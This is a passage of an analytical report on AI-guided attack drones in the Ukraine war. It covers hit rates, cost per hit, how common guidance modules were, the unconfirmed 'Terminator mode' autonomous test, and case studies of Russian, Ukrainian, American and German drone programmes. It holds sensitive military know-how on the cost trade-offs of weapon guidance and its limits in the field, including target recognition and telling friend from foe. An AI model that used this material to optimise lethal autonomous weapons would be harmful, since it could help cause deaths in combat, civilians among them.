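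The choice of missions can raise or lower the figures. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernohorenko, said in the same Reuters story that forces were using AI drones in a targeted way in special operations. Good crews and careful preparation would raise the hit rate there whatever the software did. But units often save guided drones for the targets that jamming protects best. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex described one such attack, on what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said there was "absolutely no way" to hit it without the guidance. If many guided strikes are like his, a simple comparison of hit rates would understate how much the software helps.

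An army could settle most of this cheaply by assigning guided and unguided drones at random to the same crews and the same kinds of target, counting every launch, and checking the results with a second drone. About 290 recorded launches would be enough to estimate a 75 percent hit rate to within five percentage points, and far fewer would distinguish 75 percent from 40. Ukrainian units may have run a similar test and kept the results secret, since publishing a hit rate would also show the Russians how well their defences work.

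### How many drones carried guidance in 2024 and 2025

Sources disagree about how common AI-guided drones were in 2025. In June, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale. Four months later, the Kyiv Independent called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly as terminal guidance. Pavlov and Hunder reported in November that Ukraine had rolled out dozens of such systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones.

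Sales figures help reconcile these accounts. By autumn 2024 NORDA Dynamics, one of the larger suppliers, had sold more than 15,000 units, enough for less than half a percent of the 4 million drones Ukraine then said it could make in a year. Even if thirty suppliers had each equipped 5,000 drones by late 2025, which is a generous assumption, the total of 150,000 would be under 4 percent of that capacity. A soldier could therefore see guided drones regularly and think of them as standard while the great majority of drones still flew without guidance. The institute also used a more demanding category than the Kyiv Independent, which included drones that recognise targets and cooperate with each other.

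From 2024 both armies also turned to a rival technology, FPV drones that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. The institute thinks Russian developers began making them because they didn't want to wait for machine vision to mature, and a Ukrainian company commander said his side was concentrating on them too. This is fairly good evidence that cheap AI guidance was still unreliable in 2024 and early 2025, since an army with a cheap module that reliably hit 80 percent of the time would have had less reason to rush to drones that trail a cable. The evidence is not conclusive, because the cable also gives the pilot a clear picture all the way to the target.

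The Kyiv Independent attributed the lack of anything beyond terminal guidance mainly to hardware. A drone that has lost contact can use only its onboard computer, which has to be small, light and cheap enough to throw away. Azhnyuk, who sells guidance modules and wants full autonomy, conceded that it was already feasible in one-off demonstrations but that "massive deployment" was nowhere in sight. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone-software company Sine Engineering, said his firm was not pursuing full autonomy, and pointed out that Tesla had spent ten years on self-driving cars without making one that people could be sure of.

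That judgment is now partly out of date. Within nine months Russia was sending target-selecting Molniya drones with Jetson computers against Zaporizhzhia. The hardware limit applied only to putting such computers into hundreds of thousands of cheap aircraft, which the price of the board still makes difficult.

Some of the talk about AI was also marketing. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that manufacturers compete for buyers and that AI-enabled software "sounds really cool and sexy".

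### What a hit costs

Guidance is worth buying if it lowers the cost of each hit. If a drone costs *D* and pilots flying by hand hit a fraction *p* of the time, each hit takes 1/*p* drones on average and costs *D*/*p*. If guidance adds *G* to the cost of each drone and hits a fraction *q* of the time, each hit costs (*D* + *G*)/*q*. Guidance therefore lowers the cost per hit when *G* is less than *D* × (*q*/*p* − 1).

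At a manual hit rate of 15 percent, one hit takes an average of 6.7 drones. At a guided rate of 75 percent, it takes 1.3. That is one-fifth as many drones, so guidance saves money as long as it costs less than four times as much as the drone. If the true guided rate is 40 percent, a hit takes 2.5 drones, and guidance saves money only if it costs less than 1.7 times as much as the drone.

An ordinary FPV drone costs roughly $350 to $700, based on The Fourth Law's claims about its own product. The company's module costs about $70, according to the Kyiv Independent, and adds 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone, according to DroneXL. The table uses a drone price of $500.

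| Manual hit rate | Guided hit rate | Drones per hit, manual and guided | Most that guidance can cost, relative to the drone | On a $500 drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75% | 6.7 and 1.3 | 4.0 times | $2,000 |
| 15% | 40% | 6.7 and 2.5 | 1.7 times | $833 |
| 30% | 75% | 3.3 and 1.3 | 1.5 times | $750 |
| 40% | 75% | 2.5 and 1.3 | 0.9 times | $438 |
| 50% | 75% | 2.0 and 1.3 | 0.5 times | $250 |
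| 40% | 40% | 2.5 and 2.5 | Nothing | $0 |

A $70 module is easily worth its price in every row but the last. For a unit whose manually flown drones hit 15 percent of the time, it would pay for itself by raising the rate to 17 percent. Doubts about whether the true hit rate with the module is 75 percent or 40 therefore hardly matter to an army deciding whether to buy it.

Hit rates matter much more when the computer is expensive. With a $399 Jetson board, the drone costs $899. If it hits 75 percent of the time, each hit costs about $1,200, compared with $3,333 for a pilot who hits 15 percent of the time and $1,250 for one who hits 40 percent. If the drone hits only 40 percent of the time, each hit costs about $2,250, so the board still saves money for a unit of beginners but wastes it for a unit of good pilots. Buyers therefore need to be fairly sure of the hit rate before putting target-recognising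 computers on the cheapest drones.

Price per hit leaves out the crew. An FPV strike takes three to six people, who have to get near the front and risk their lives there. If their time, transport and danger are valued at $500 per launch, the same as a $500 drone, every dollar limit in the table doubles. Counting the crew strengthens the case for guidance wherever guidance raises the hit rate at all, and an army that is short of people may care more about launches per hit than dollars per hit.

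The averages also apply only when a crew launches one drone and sees the result before deciding whether to send another. A commander who needs to hit a target immediately has to send several at once. Two drones with a 75 percent hit rate have a 94 percent chance of at least one hit. Matching that takes about 17 drones at a 15 percent hit rate, or five or six at 40 percent. These figures assume that drones fail independently, but one jammer or fog bank can stop a whole group.

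A hit doesn't always disable the target, either. CSIS's interviewees said guided drones strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so they are likely to hit a tank or a trench but not necessarily at its weakest point, which a skilled pilot can aim for. If half of a guided drone's hits disable a tank, compared with three-quarters of a skilled pilot's, a guided drone with the 75 percent hit rate disables tanks only as often as a skilled pilot with a 50 percent hit rate, and the price limits in the table fall accordingly.

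Guidance kits also have to be adapted to each type of drone before the first flight. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company whose kit detects targets and can lock on to them, told CSIS that fitting it to a new type takes from several weeks to a month of manual adjustment. The cost of that work is trivial when spread over 10,000 drones, but for a workshop that makes 50 and then changes the design, it could exceed the cost of the modules.

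### Conditions that tests don't reproduce

Makers' specifications for AI-guided drones differ considerably from frontline reports from the same months. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that recognition software could identify targets at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and at 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. Two months later, a manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Two products that CSIS examined could reportedly strike vehicles moving at 64 and 80 kilometres an hour, but the same manufacturer said that drones had trouble homing in on moving targets, and Euromaidan Press (2025) wrote in September that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit them.

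Some of the gap probably comes from different products and different drones, and much of the rest from test conditions that the makers chose.

Fog, rain, snow and darkness all degrade ordinary cameras. The Kyiv Independent described a field test in western Ukraine in which a small attack drone called the D4 had to find a parked car using a reconnaissance drone's pictures. Light rain blurred its camera soon after launch, and it wandered off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself and reaching the car. It succeeded because nothing was trying to shoot it down. Bad weather stops piloted drones as well. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*, cloud and rain in October and November 2025 grounded Ukrainian drones often enough to let more Russian soldiers slip forward at a time.

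Both armies also put out inflatable tanks and dummy guns and hide the real ones. CSIS says in its summary that AI counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but later lists them among the main problems for both recognition software and human operators. Both may be true at different times, since a model may spot a decoy it saw in training better than a tired soldier does, then miss the next design completely.

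AI-guided drones make mistakes that don't resemble a person's. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. More recently, some Russian vehicles have appeared with zebra-like stripes that their crews hope will confuse AI-assisted drones, as a photograph in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) shows. Whether the stripes work is unknown, but that crews are trying them suggests AI-guided drones have become common enough to worry about. This is a small piece of evidence of their use that doesn't come from a manufacturer.

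The drones' own equipment keeps changing too. Adjustments that worked with one camera or airframe can fail with another, as the Illinois racing team found when it moved its software to a different drone. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine has an enormous stock of combat video, but most of it comes from cheap analogue cameras. She said models trained on it can distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

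Hit rates don't capture that last weakness. They usually measure how often a drone struck the target its pilot chose. A miss mostly just wastes a drone when a person chooses the target, but once software does, how often it chooses wrongly matters more, because a drone could hit 80 percent of the objects it selects even if some of them are ambulances.

### What people still decided in late 2026

By autumn 2026, both sides routinely used terminal guidance, and software had taken over more of the related tasks. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), published in September by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes under jamming, but says the technology can't yet fully replace the operator. 24 Kanal's *Автономність без контролю* (2026), published the same month, also says people have the decisive role, and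 reports a warning from Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's drone forces, about losing control of military AI.

In March, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade talked about their Bumblebee drones, which come from Swift Beat, a company of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the software picks a particular target from a database, locks on and carries the drone to the strike, with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" might mean that the drone finishes an attack a person began, or that it conducts the entire attack, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The article is an interview with the communications director of The Fourth Law, so the maker of the module behind the 20-to-80 claim was again explaining the technology to the public.

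*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, says Russian drones and missiles already routinely navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with an operator. According to the report, Ukrainian intelligence has also begun to report drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose their own targets, along with the V2U and Molniyas that fly without a communications link.

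Long-range attacks have developed differently because the aircraft spend hours beyond the range of ordinary radio. CSIS reported that the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone, accounted for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flew parts of its route by itself, but in early 2025 its final approach was still mainly manual. An operator described getting a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages that covered the flight minute by minute. People do so much of the work before launch that a drone can fly a long way alone without making any important decisions. By June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was also using AI to prepare the routes, Euromaidan Press reported.

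In October 2025 the Kyiv Independent wrote that there was no chance Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones choose their own targets, because they fly over so many Russian civilians. Ukraine's former defence minister has since described tests of target-selecting drones in Crimea, which is occupied Ukrainian territory and much closer than most refineries. The prediction may still hold for flights deep into Russia, but it no longer applies to all of Ukraine's drones.

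People will probably hand the decision to attack over to AI soonest with interceptor drones, which chase other drones, because the targets are fast and carry no one, and mistakes in an empty sky do less harm. But progress on interceptors was slower than the publicity suggested. In autumn 2025 Ukraine's deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko told the BBC that a fully automated interceptor did not exist yet and that the ministry had "partly implemented it in some devices" (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*).

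A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that terminal guidance was common, that a person still chose the target in nearly all attacks, and that drones that chose their own targets were a small minority in both armies. Accounts from soldiers, drone makers and officials on one side of the war support the first two points, but the size of the minority is close to a guess. About the most precise account comes from a Ukrainian National Guard developer known as "Walrus", who told Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely.

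### The "Terminator mode" test

New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that in 2024 Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to a section of the front near Chasiv Yar and Bakhmut, where they entered what their makers called "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever their software found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) and many other outlets repeated the account as the first time autonomous drones had killed people. Kargu drones may have done so in Libya in 2020, so the Ukrainian attack may not have been the first even if the account is true.

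The account's only source is the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who spoke to the magazine at a press event that Ukraine's embassy hosted in London. He said the drones had no connection to anyone and that "everything it sees will be killed". According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, he also said that his present company, Aero Center, had no part in the test but that he had first-hand knowledge of it, which could mean that he was there or that he heard about it from people who were. No participant has come forward by name, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to.

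The drones sent back no video, so nobody watched the attack. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten attack drones had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed one truck. They inferred this from wreckage and bodies at a heavily contested part of the front, where something else could have killed the soldiers before or after the test.

Even at face value, the result is modest. If each of those three losses took one drone, three of the ten drones succeeded and seven found nothing, missed or crashed. That result is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, a range that includes most estimates for ordinary pilots but not the 70 to 80 percent quoted for terminal guidance. Several drones may have hit the same truck, in which case more than three succeeded. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military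 value of keeping people involved. There has been no public sign of a follow-up in two years, which fits that conclusion but could also be due to secrecy.

Ukraine's policy on AI targeting is also unclear. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of interception, which, taken literally, would ban the terminal guidance that Ukraine buys by the thousand. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous final targeting of people, which fits known practice much better. It adds that officials at the London event said the government was discussing with companies whether to relax the ban. Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones, would benefit if it did.

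Small Wars Journal's report of the claim kept the qualifier "if confirmed", but other versions dropped it within a day. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public database of AI incidents. On 11 June the database had an AI-written entry, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), which called the test the first confirmed case of AI systems causing human deaths in combat. Anyone who counts autonomous attacks from such a database will include this one, though the only source is one manufacturer describing a test that his company did not conduct.

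## Case studies in moving from prototype to mass production

Small attack drones with terminal guidance went from trials to everyday use in Ukraine in about two years. Over roughly the same period, the Pentagon tried to give its forces several thousand autonomous systems and delivered hundreds. Comparing such cases can help show what held the slower builders back. Choussat's argument implies that they lacked a component, the Gillis argument that their testing and manufacturing were weak, and Horowitz's that they were short of money or their organisations resisted change. The comparison is biased, because journalists mostly write about drones that succeed conspicuously or embarrass a well-known company, and most projects do neither.

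### Molniya, Lancet and Kronshtadt

Russia's Molniya attack drone started in garages. Bondar traces it to the "people's VPK", a loose community of engineers and volunteers who build military equipment outside the state's design bureaus. Small teams modified the drone quickly, working directly with the soldiers who flew it. The government then paid to expand production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of it. Reports of the Molniya at the front began in May 2024. Sixteen months later, in September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 version, compared with about 400 Lancets.

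Russia probably spent more on Lancets than on Molniyas that month, even though it launched fewer of them. The Lancets, at $50,000 each, cost about $20 million. The Molniyas would have cost about $660,000 at the reported early price of $300 each, and $11 million at $5,000 each. At $5,000, a Molniya needs to succeed only a tenth as often as a Lancet to achieve the same number of successes per dollar, but launch counts don't show whether it does.

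The Molniya's design suited factory production. It used materials that almost any workshop can cut, parts that many suppliers sell, and only simple homing software, so a manufacturer had very little left to invent.

The Russian state funded the Molniya after the drone had worked in combat, so it did not have to risk money on an untested design. According to Bondar, the state's help with scaling set the Molniya apart from hundreds of similar garage projects, so its success is a poor guide to any one workshop's chances. Volunteer workshops seem to be a good source of designs for a state that can choose among them, but a workshop seems unlikely to reach mass production on its own. Russia has since made this selection more routine. In August 2025, the volunteer network Project Archangel agreed with the arms maker Kalashnikov to evaluate independent developers' designs and pick some for larger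 production.

Kronshtadt, which makes the Orion surveillance and strike drone, is privately held, according to Bondar, but depends on government contracts and works closely with state research institutes. In 2021 it presented Grom, a large uncrewed combat aircraft that would direct up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. (Kronshtadt called the small drones Molniya too, but they seem to have no connection with the volunteers' aircraft.) Two years later the company announced that a partner would help it develop swarm-control software, which Bondar reads as a sign that its own efforts had failed. It showed a revised airframe at the Army-2024 arms exhibition. Bondar found no public evidence that the swarm functions had reached the field, and her Ukrainian military contacts could not confirm any use of them. Since Russia often sends half-finished systems into combat, the lack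 of confirmed use is fairly strong evidence that the functions had not been fielded. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. It had lost a strategic investor, its debts were growing, and its subcontractors were suing it.

Bondar concludes that overpromising and dependence on state contracts hurt Kronshtadt, while low cost and feedback from soldiers helped the Molniya. That is plausible, but the two projects also had very different aims. Kronshtadt promised coordination that nobody had shown working, and Ukrainian air defences repeatedly shot down its large aircraft. A small garage workshop that promised a ten-drone swarm would probably have failed too.

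The Lancet also counts against any simple rule that volunteers beat established firms. Its maker, ZALA, has ties to Kalashnikov and sells civilian drones that watch pipelines and spot wildfires. Those drones carry recognition software called IRRA. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that he could switch on a feature called "Ira" for the last part of an attack, and Bondar infers from this that the weapon and the civilian drones share software. The inference is reasonable, but a similar name in one interview is thin evidence. If it is right, pipeline companies have been paying for part of the weapon's testing, which is the kind of civilian help that Horowitz expected to speed diffusion.

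Bondar thinks training mattered more than hardware. In August 2024 the Russian defence ministry set up a centre called Rubicon, which absorbed some of the best volunteer drone units. Its operators went to different sectors of the front, fought there, and taught local units their methods. Ukrainian units noticed abrupt improvements in Russian drone tactics. In 2025 Russia built a new military branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, around Rubicon. Training elsewhere remained uneven, and some contract soldiers got only three weeks in total before going to the front.

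### Ukrainian purchases after the first 10,000

Ukraine does not seem to have published a total for the AI-enhanced drones it has bought since its 2024 order for 10,000, so the growth is hard to measure. The best recent indication is NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), which reported in October that dozens of Ukrainian units were using an autonomous drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company The Fourth Law. That is wide distribution, but the number of units doesn't show how many of the drones each one has or how often it uses them.

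Azhnyuk also told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective". The hit rates he had cited a year earlier amount to a fourfold increase.

In December Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reported that the two firms would combine to expand production of autonomy systems and cameras, and planned to release their first thermal cameras for drones in 2027. Azhnyuk runs both firms, so this is closer to a reorganisation than to a merger of rivals. It still suggests that a leading maker of guidance software sees cameras as its next constraint. Recognition software is limited by the images it receives, and a thermal camera lets it work at night.

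CSIS found that Ukrainian officials were classifying autonomy modules as separate components, giving them official codes in line with NATO standards and taking them into formal service. This makes guidance easier to buy, because an army can order the module without approving a whole new aircraft each time a workshop changes its frame. Makers also encrypt the software, because an enemy who captures a drone can copy its hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce software it can't read.

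Demand also contributed much to the move to mass production. In *‘We don’t have infantry’*, Livingstone (2026) reported in February that Ukrainian frontline units often had 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they were supposed to have, and that analysts put the overall shortfall at about 300,000. Unlike most peacetime customers, an army in that position will accept a module that works most of the time and will tell the maker within days what went wrong.

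### Replicator and Drone Dominance

The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023 and promised multiple thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that it had delivered hundreds by the deadline, and the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* gives the same order of magnitude, citing a former official. Replicator's defenders also told MeriTalk that hundreds of drones had reached troops, with thousands more on contract, and called this major progress. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

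Drone Dominance, its successor for small attack drones, works more like the Russian system. Vendors bring finished drones to a competition called a Gauntlet, soldiers fly them, and the Pentagon buys from the highest scorers. Twenty-five firms were invited to the first Gauntlet, held at Fort Benning in February 2026, and eleven won orders. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a plan to spend about $150 million on 30,000 drones, or $5,000 each. The Pentagon wants to cut the price to about $3,000 and field more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

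The winners of the first Drone Dominance Gauntlet were supposed to deliver half their orders in two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. On 25 August, more than five months after the competition, the programme's tracker showed that 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered had been delivered, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). Three of the eleven firms had finished, and the other eight had together delivered roughly half of their combined orders. One of the eight, Eric Schmidt's Perennial Autonomy, had delivered none, perhaps because it had taken over another winner's place. All the deliveries from three firms, including one that had finished, were still awaiting inspection.

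Inside Unmanned Systems attributes the problem to a shortage of parts, not of effort or money. American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese motors, batteries, sensors and chips that go into most Ukrainian and Russian drones, and American and European factories don't yet make enough substitutes. Officials expected the shortage and designed the programme partly to expose it, hoping that guaranteed orders would persuade suppliers to expand. The Pentagon has also lent one American manufacturer $800 million to make components.

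Choussat's view predicts a missing component like this one, but this one is ordinary and already on sale. Hobbyists can order it from China, while the US military, with the largest defense budget in the world, has to wait for someone to build a factory. The rule also helps explain the price. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, American unit costs are approaching those in Russia and Ukraine, but $5,000 is 7 to 14 times what an ordinary FPV drone costs in Ukraine. The American figure may cover more than the aircraft.

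Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that all 11 models soldiers tested at long distance in the second Gauntlet reached 15 kilometres. In the first, only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres. The first figure counts drones and the second counts models, and a model can reach 15 kilometres once and fail on its other flights. Still, a gain that large within a year probably reflects a real improvement in the drones. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 more.

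Much of this has little to do with autonomy. The department describes the drones as AI-enabled, yet the highest scorer in the first Gauntlet was the Shrike 10 Fiber, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. Its name suggests that a pilot steers it through a fibre-optic cable.

Delivery totals need the same care because they can combine different kinds of systems. In November the department announced that it had sent more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems in 2026 to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 were counter-drone systems and about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, so counting the whole total as attack drones would overstate their number by a factor of about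 19.

### Helsing, Stark and Anduril

The step from prototype to product is better documented for Western start-ups, because reporters have covered their failures and the firms have responded. The largest dispute concerns Helsing, a Munich company that investors valued at around €12 billion in 2025. In 2024 it agreed to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 attack drones, built with a Ukrainian company, and it later agreed to supply 6,000 of its own HX-2 drones.

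Kyiv Post summarised a Bloomberg investigation from January 2026, which drew on a German defence ministry presentation and five people in Germany and Ukraine. According to the presentation, about 40 percent of the HF-1s that Helsing had shipped were still in Ukrainian storage. Only a quarter of HX-2s launched in frontline tests by one regiment. Both models were supposed to have three AI functions, including terminal guidance, but had none. Militarnyi's *German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* adds that Bloomberg's sources blamed the launch catapult, and cites a 35 percent hit rate reported by the newspaper Welt.

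Helsing (2026) replied the same day that the HX-2 had passed its frontline tests, that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more, and that it had scored at or near 100 percent in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. The ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. The Kenyan trial deserves some weight because, according to Molinelli (2025) in *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*, British soldiers flew 14 of the 15 HX-2 missions and company staff flew only the first. But nobody in Kenya was trying to jam the drones as the Russian army does, so a high score there and a low one in Ukraine could both be right.

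*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, describes a Ukrainian crew using the HX-2 near Pokrovsk in March 2026. The crew chose a day with a good forecast, but the motor failed to start on the catapult, the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station, and then cloud moved in and the pilot had to abandon the flight. On the next mission the crew hit a truck. The pilot said the software could find targets by itself and fly the drone into one after he confirmed it, so the missing AI had apparently been added by then.

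The same unit's sergeant said the HF-1 had also performed badly at first, but that Helsing had improved it after complaints and it now hit more than half its targets in that sector. Soldiers have a support chat with the company. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for anyone to judge the drone's wartime performance, a more modest claim than its January statement.

Stark, a Berlin company founded in 2024, had a worse start. Its Virtus drone missed on all four strike attempts in trials with British and German forces in October 2025. The Jerusalem Post relays accounts that one drone veered off course and another's battery caught fire on impact. In Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, Stark said the trials were experimental and that it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm,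 failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark* reports that the company brought four drones to the Kenyan exercise and launched two. Both figures could be right if the dozen missions were flights without a strike, or took place outside the exercise.

By December the head of the German armed forces, Carsten Breuer, was citing hit probabilities above 90 percent for both the Virtus and the HX-2, according to DroneXL (2026). If the October drone had already hit 90 percent of the time, the chance of missing all four attempts would have been one in 10,000. Either Stark fixed something important in two months or the December test was much easier. Stark's remark that it had crashed a hundred times, which The Spectator Australia quotes with some scorn, is consistent with the company fixing problems quickly.

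Germany then planned contracts worth €536 million for the two companies, within a framework that could reach €4.3 billion. Both drones had passed trials with live warheads by November 2026, but Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that the firm orders, which are much smaller, cover only qualification, the testing required before Germany buys in quantity. In *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026), Höller expects first deliveries and troop training before the end of December. On that schedule, Stark's first deliveries to German soldiers would come a little over a year after its four misses.

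Anduril, the largest of the new American defence firms, faced similar reports in late 2025. Semafor lists crashing drones and failing undersea vehicles among them. A spokeswoman told Reuters that the failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that Anduril's Altius attack drone had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed. OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an AI-written database entry, reports that the Altius-600M hit every target in Taiwanese live-fire tests at sea in 2026, but does not give the number of shots. Even five hits out of five would be compatible with a true hit rate as low as 55 percent.

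The firms are right that engineers learn by breaking things, and a company with no crashes is probably not testing hard enough. But their replies give incomplete figures. Anduril reported hours but not failures, Stark reported crashes but not the number of flights, and Helsing reported percentages but not the counts behind them. Buyers, and anyone else trying to judge how far these products have come, need the number of launches and the number of hits under stated conditions.

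### What a hobbyist's prototype lacks

These cases show more specifically what separates a drone like the one Wenus and Lukoszko made in a few hours from one that an army can use.

Battlefield data is the clearest difference. In September 2026 Ukraine agreed to let up to 12 British defence companies train AI on five million frames of combat footage (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). The companies work inside a protected Ukrainian system, Avengers Labs, and can't take the data away. At five seconds a frame, labelling them all would take one person more than three years of full-time work. Frames from the same video look much alike, so there are far fewer than five million distinct examples. Even so, established arms companies want access, which suggests that neither public pictures nor their own test ranges are a good substitute.

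Quality control is harder to see because its main result is fewer failures. The HX-2 had a working design but still had launch failures at the front. The American programme inspects drones before accepting them, and thousands were awaiting inspection in August. A hobbyist with one aircraft repairs whatever breaks and never learns how often the same part would fail across a thousand copies.

Mass production requires a steady supply of identical parts. If a camera sells out, the builder may have to adjust the software to work with a different one, so a shortage can cause extra work as well as delay. Neros, the only Gauntlet winner to earn a bonus order for early delivery, had specialised in mass production before the competition began. It had also been the only one of three firms to complete an earlier army order.

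Operators in the first Gauntlet got a two-hour training session with each system. Learning to use drones well takes much longer, and Russia addressed this with Rubicon's travelling teachers. A lone builder is usually the only person trained on his machine, so he can't tell which of its quirks would stop someone else from using it.

Drones need continual updating. In Senate testimony, West (2026), who heads the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, described vendors working with frontline test units and revising their drones every week or month. Helsing says it keeps adapting the HX-2 as Russian jamming changes. Kronshtadt sells Mushtra-E, a system that lets an air force retrain its recognition models on footage from its own drones, and that covers each step from collecting the images to loading the new model. The idea addresses a real need, but Bondar found no information on how well the system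 works.

Armies also have to put new weapons through legal review and testing. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check whether a new weapon would break international law, and Germany's qualification trials and the Pentagon's senior reviews add national requirements. A hobbyist can skip these steps and finish sooner, but no lawful army could issue his weapon, and he would have no test records to show that it does what he thinks it does.

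None of the six inputs is secret knowledge. Each takes time, money, people or contact with an enemy. A small group could buy some of them, but a cheaper edge AI board does not provide any of them.

### Engineering problems and research problems

If an army has made a capability work repeatedly against an enemy who resists, other builders face an engineering or industrial problem, however expensive. If no army has, including those of states with combat data and thousands of engineers, the problem is probably still research. This test is rough and can go wrong, because armies keep successes secret and some apparent research problems may be solvable with more data.

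| Problem | Best evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Homing on a target a person has chosen | Russia puts it on every mass-produced Molniya; Ukraine buys it as a module | Engineering, largely done |
| Making thousands of drones that behave alike | Late Gauntlet orders; HX-2 launch failures | Engineering and industry |
| Getting steady parts without Chinese suppliers | Inside Unmanned Systems on American shortages | Industry |
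| Finding conspicuous objects in a given area | Limited Russian use of the V2U and Molniya | Mostly engineering; reliability unknown |
| Keeping recognition up to date | Ukraine's shared combat footage | Engineering that never ends |
| Coordinating a swarm that adapts to losses | Small experiments; Kronshtadt's unfielded designs | Partly research |
| Telling friend from foe, and soldier from civilian | No fielded system known to do it reliably | Research |
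| Recognising surrender | No known attempt at the front | Research |
| Verifying how the software will behave in new conditions | Test counts far below what strong claims need | Research |

Better recognition alone can't tell friend from foe. Both armies in Ukraine drive T-72 tanks, so a program can identify every vehicle's model correctly and still not determine which side it belongs to. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian military's long-term answer is a live picture of the battlefield, available to every autonomous system, that would show where friendly troops are. But a jammed drone can't receive that picture. Commanders can avoid part of the problem by sending such drones only where they believe there are no friendly troops. That relies on a person's knowledge of the area at launch, and it doesn't protect civilians who enter afterwards.

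Surrender is even harder for software to recognize. The law of war forbids attacks on a soldier who clearly shows an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to fight. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said he saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he gave himself up. A pilot watching through the camera may notice a soldier's raised hands. Recognition software learns what things look like, but surrender depends on what a person intends. The signs vary, some people fake them, and a camera may see them for only a second or two. The HX-2's pilot said its software could not yet tell whether a vehicle had already been destroyed, which should be an easier judgment.

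Swarms fall between the two categories, partly because the word covers several things. An army can launch many drones at once without coordinating them, and software that divides targets among them before launch is ordinary engineering. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that drones which communicate, decide and adapt together did not yet exist and would need substantial advances in algorithms and communication. Ukraine has since begun using some swarm technology, and Bondar infers that V2Us may keep formation by recognising markings on each other's wings. No public evidence shows a swarm that can reorganise itself while being jammed and losing drones to enemy fire, the capability Kronshtadt promised in 2021.

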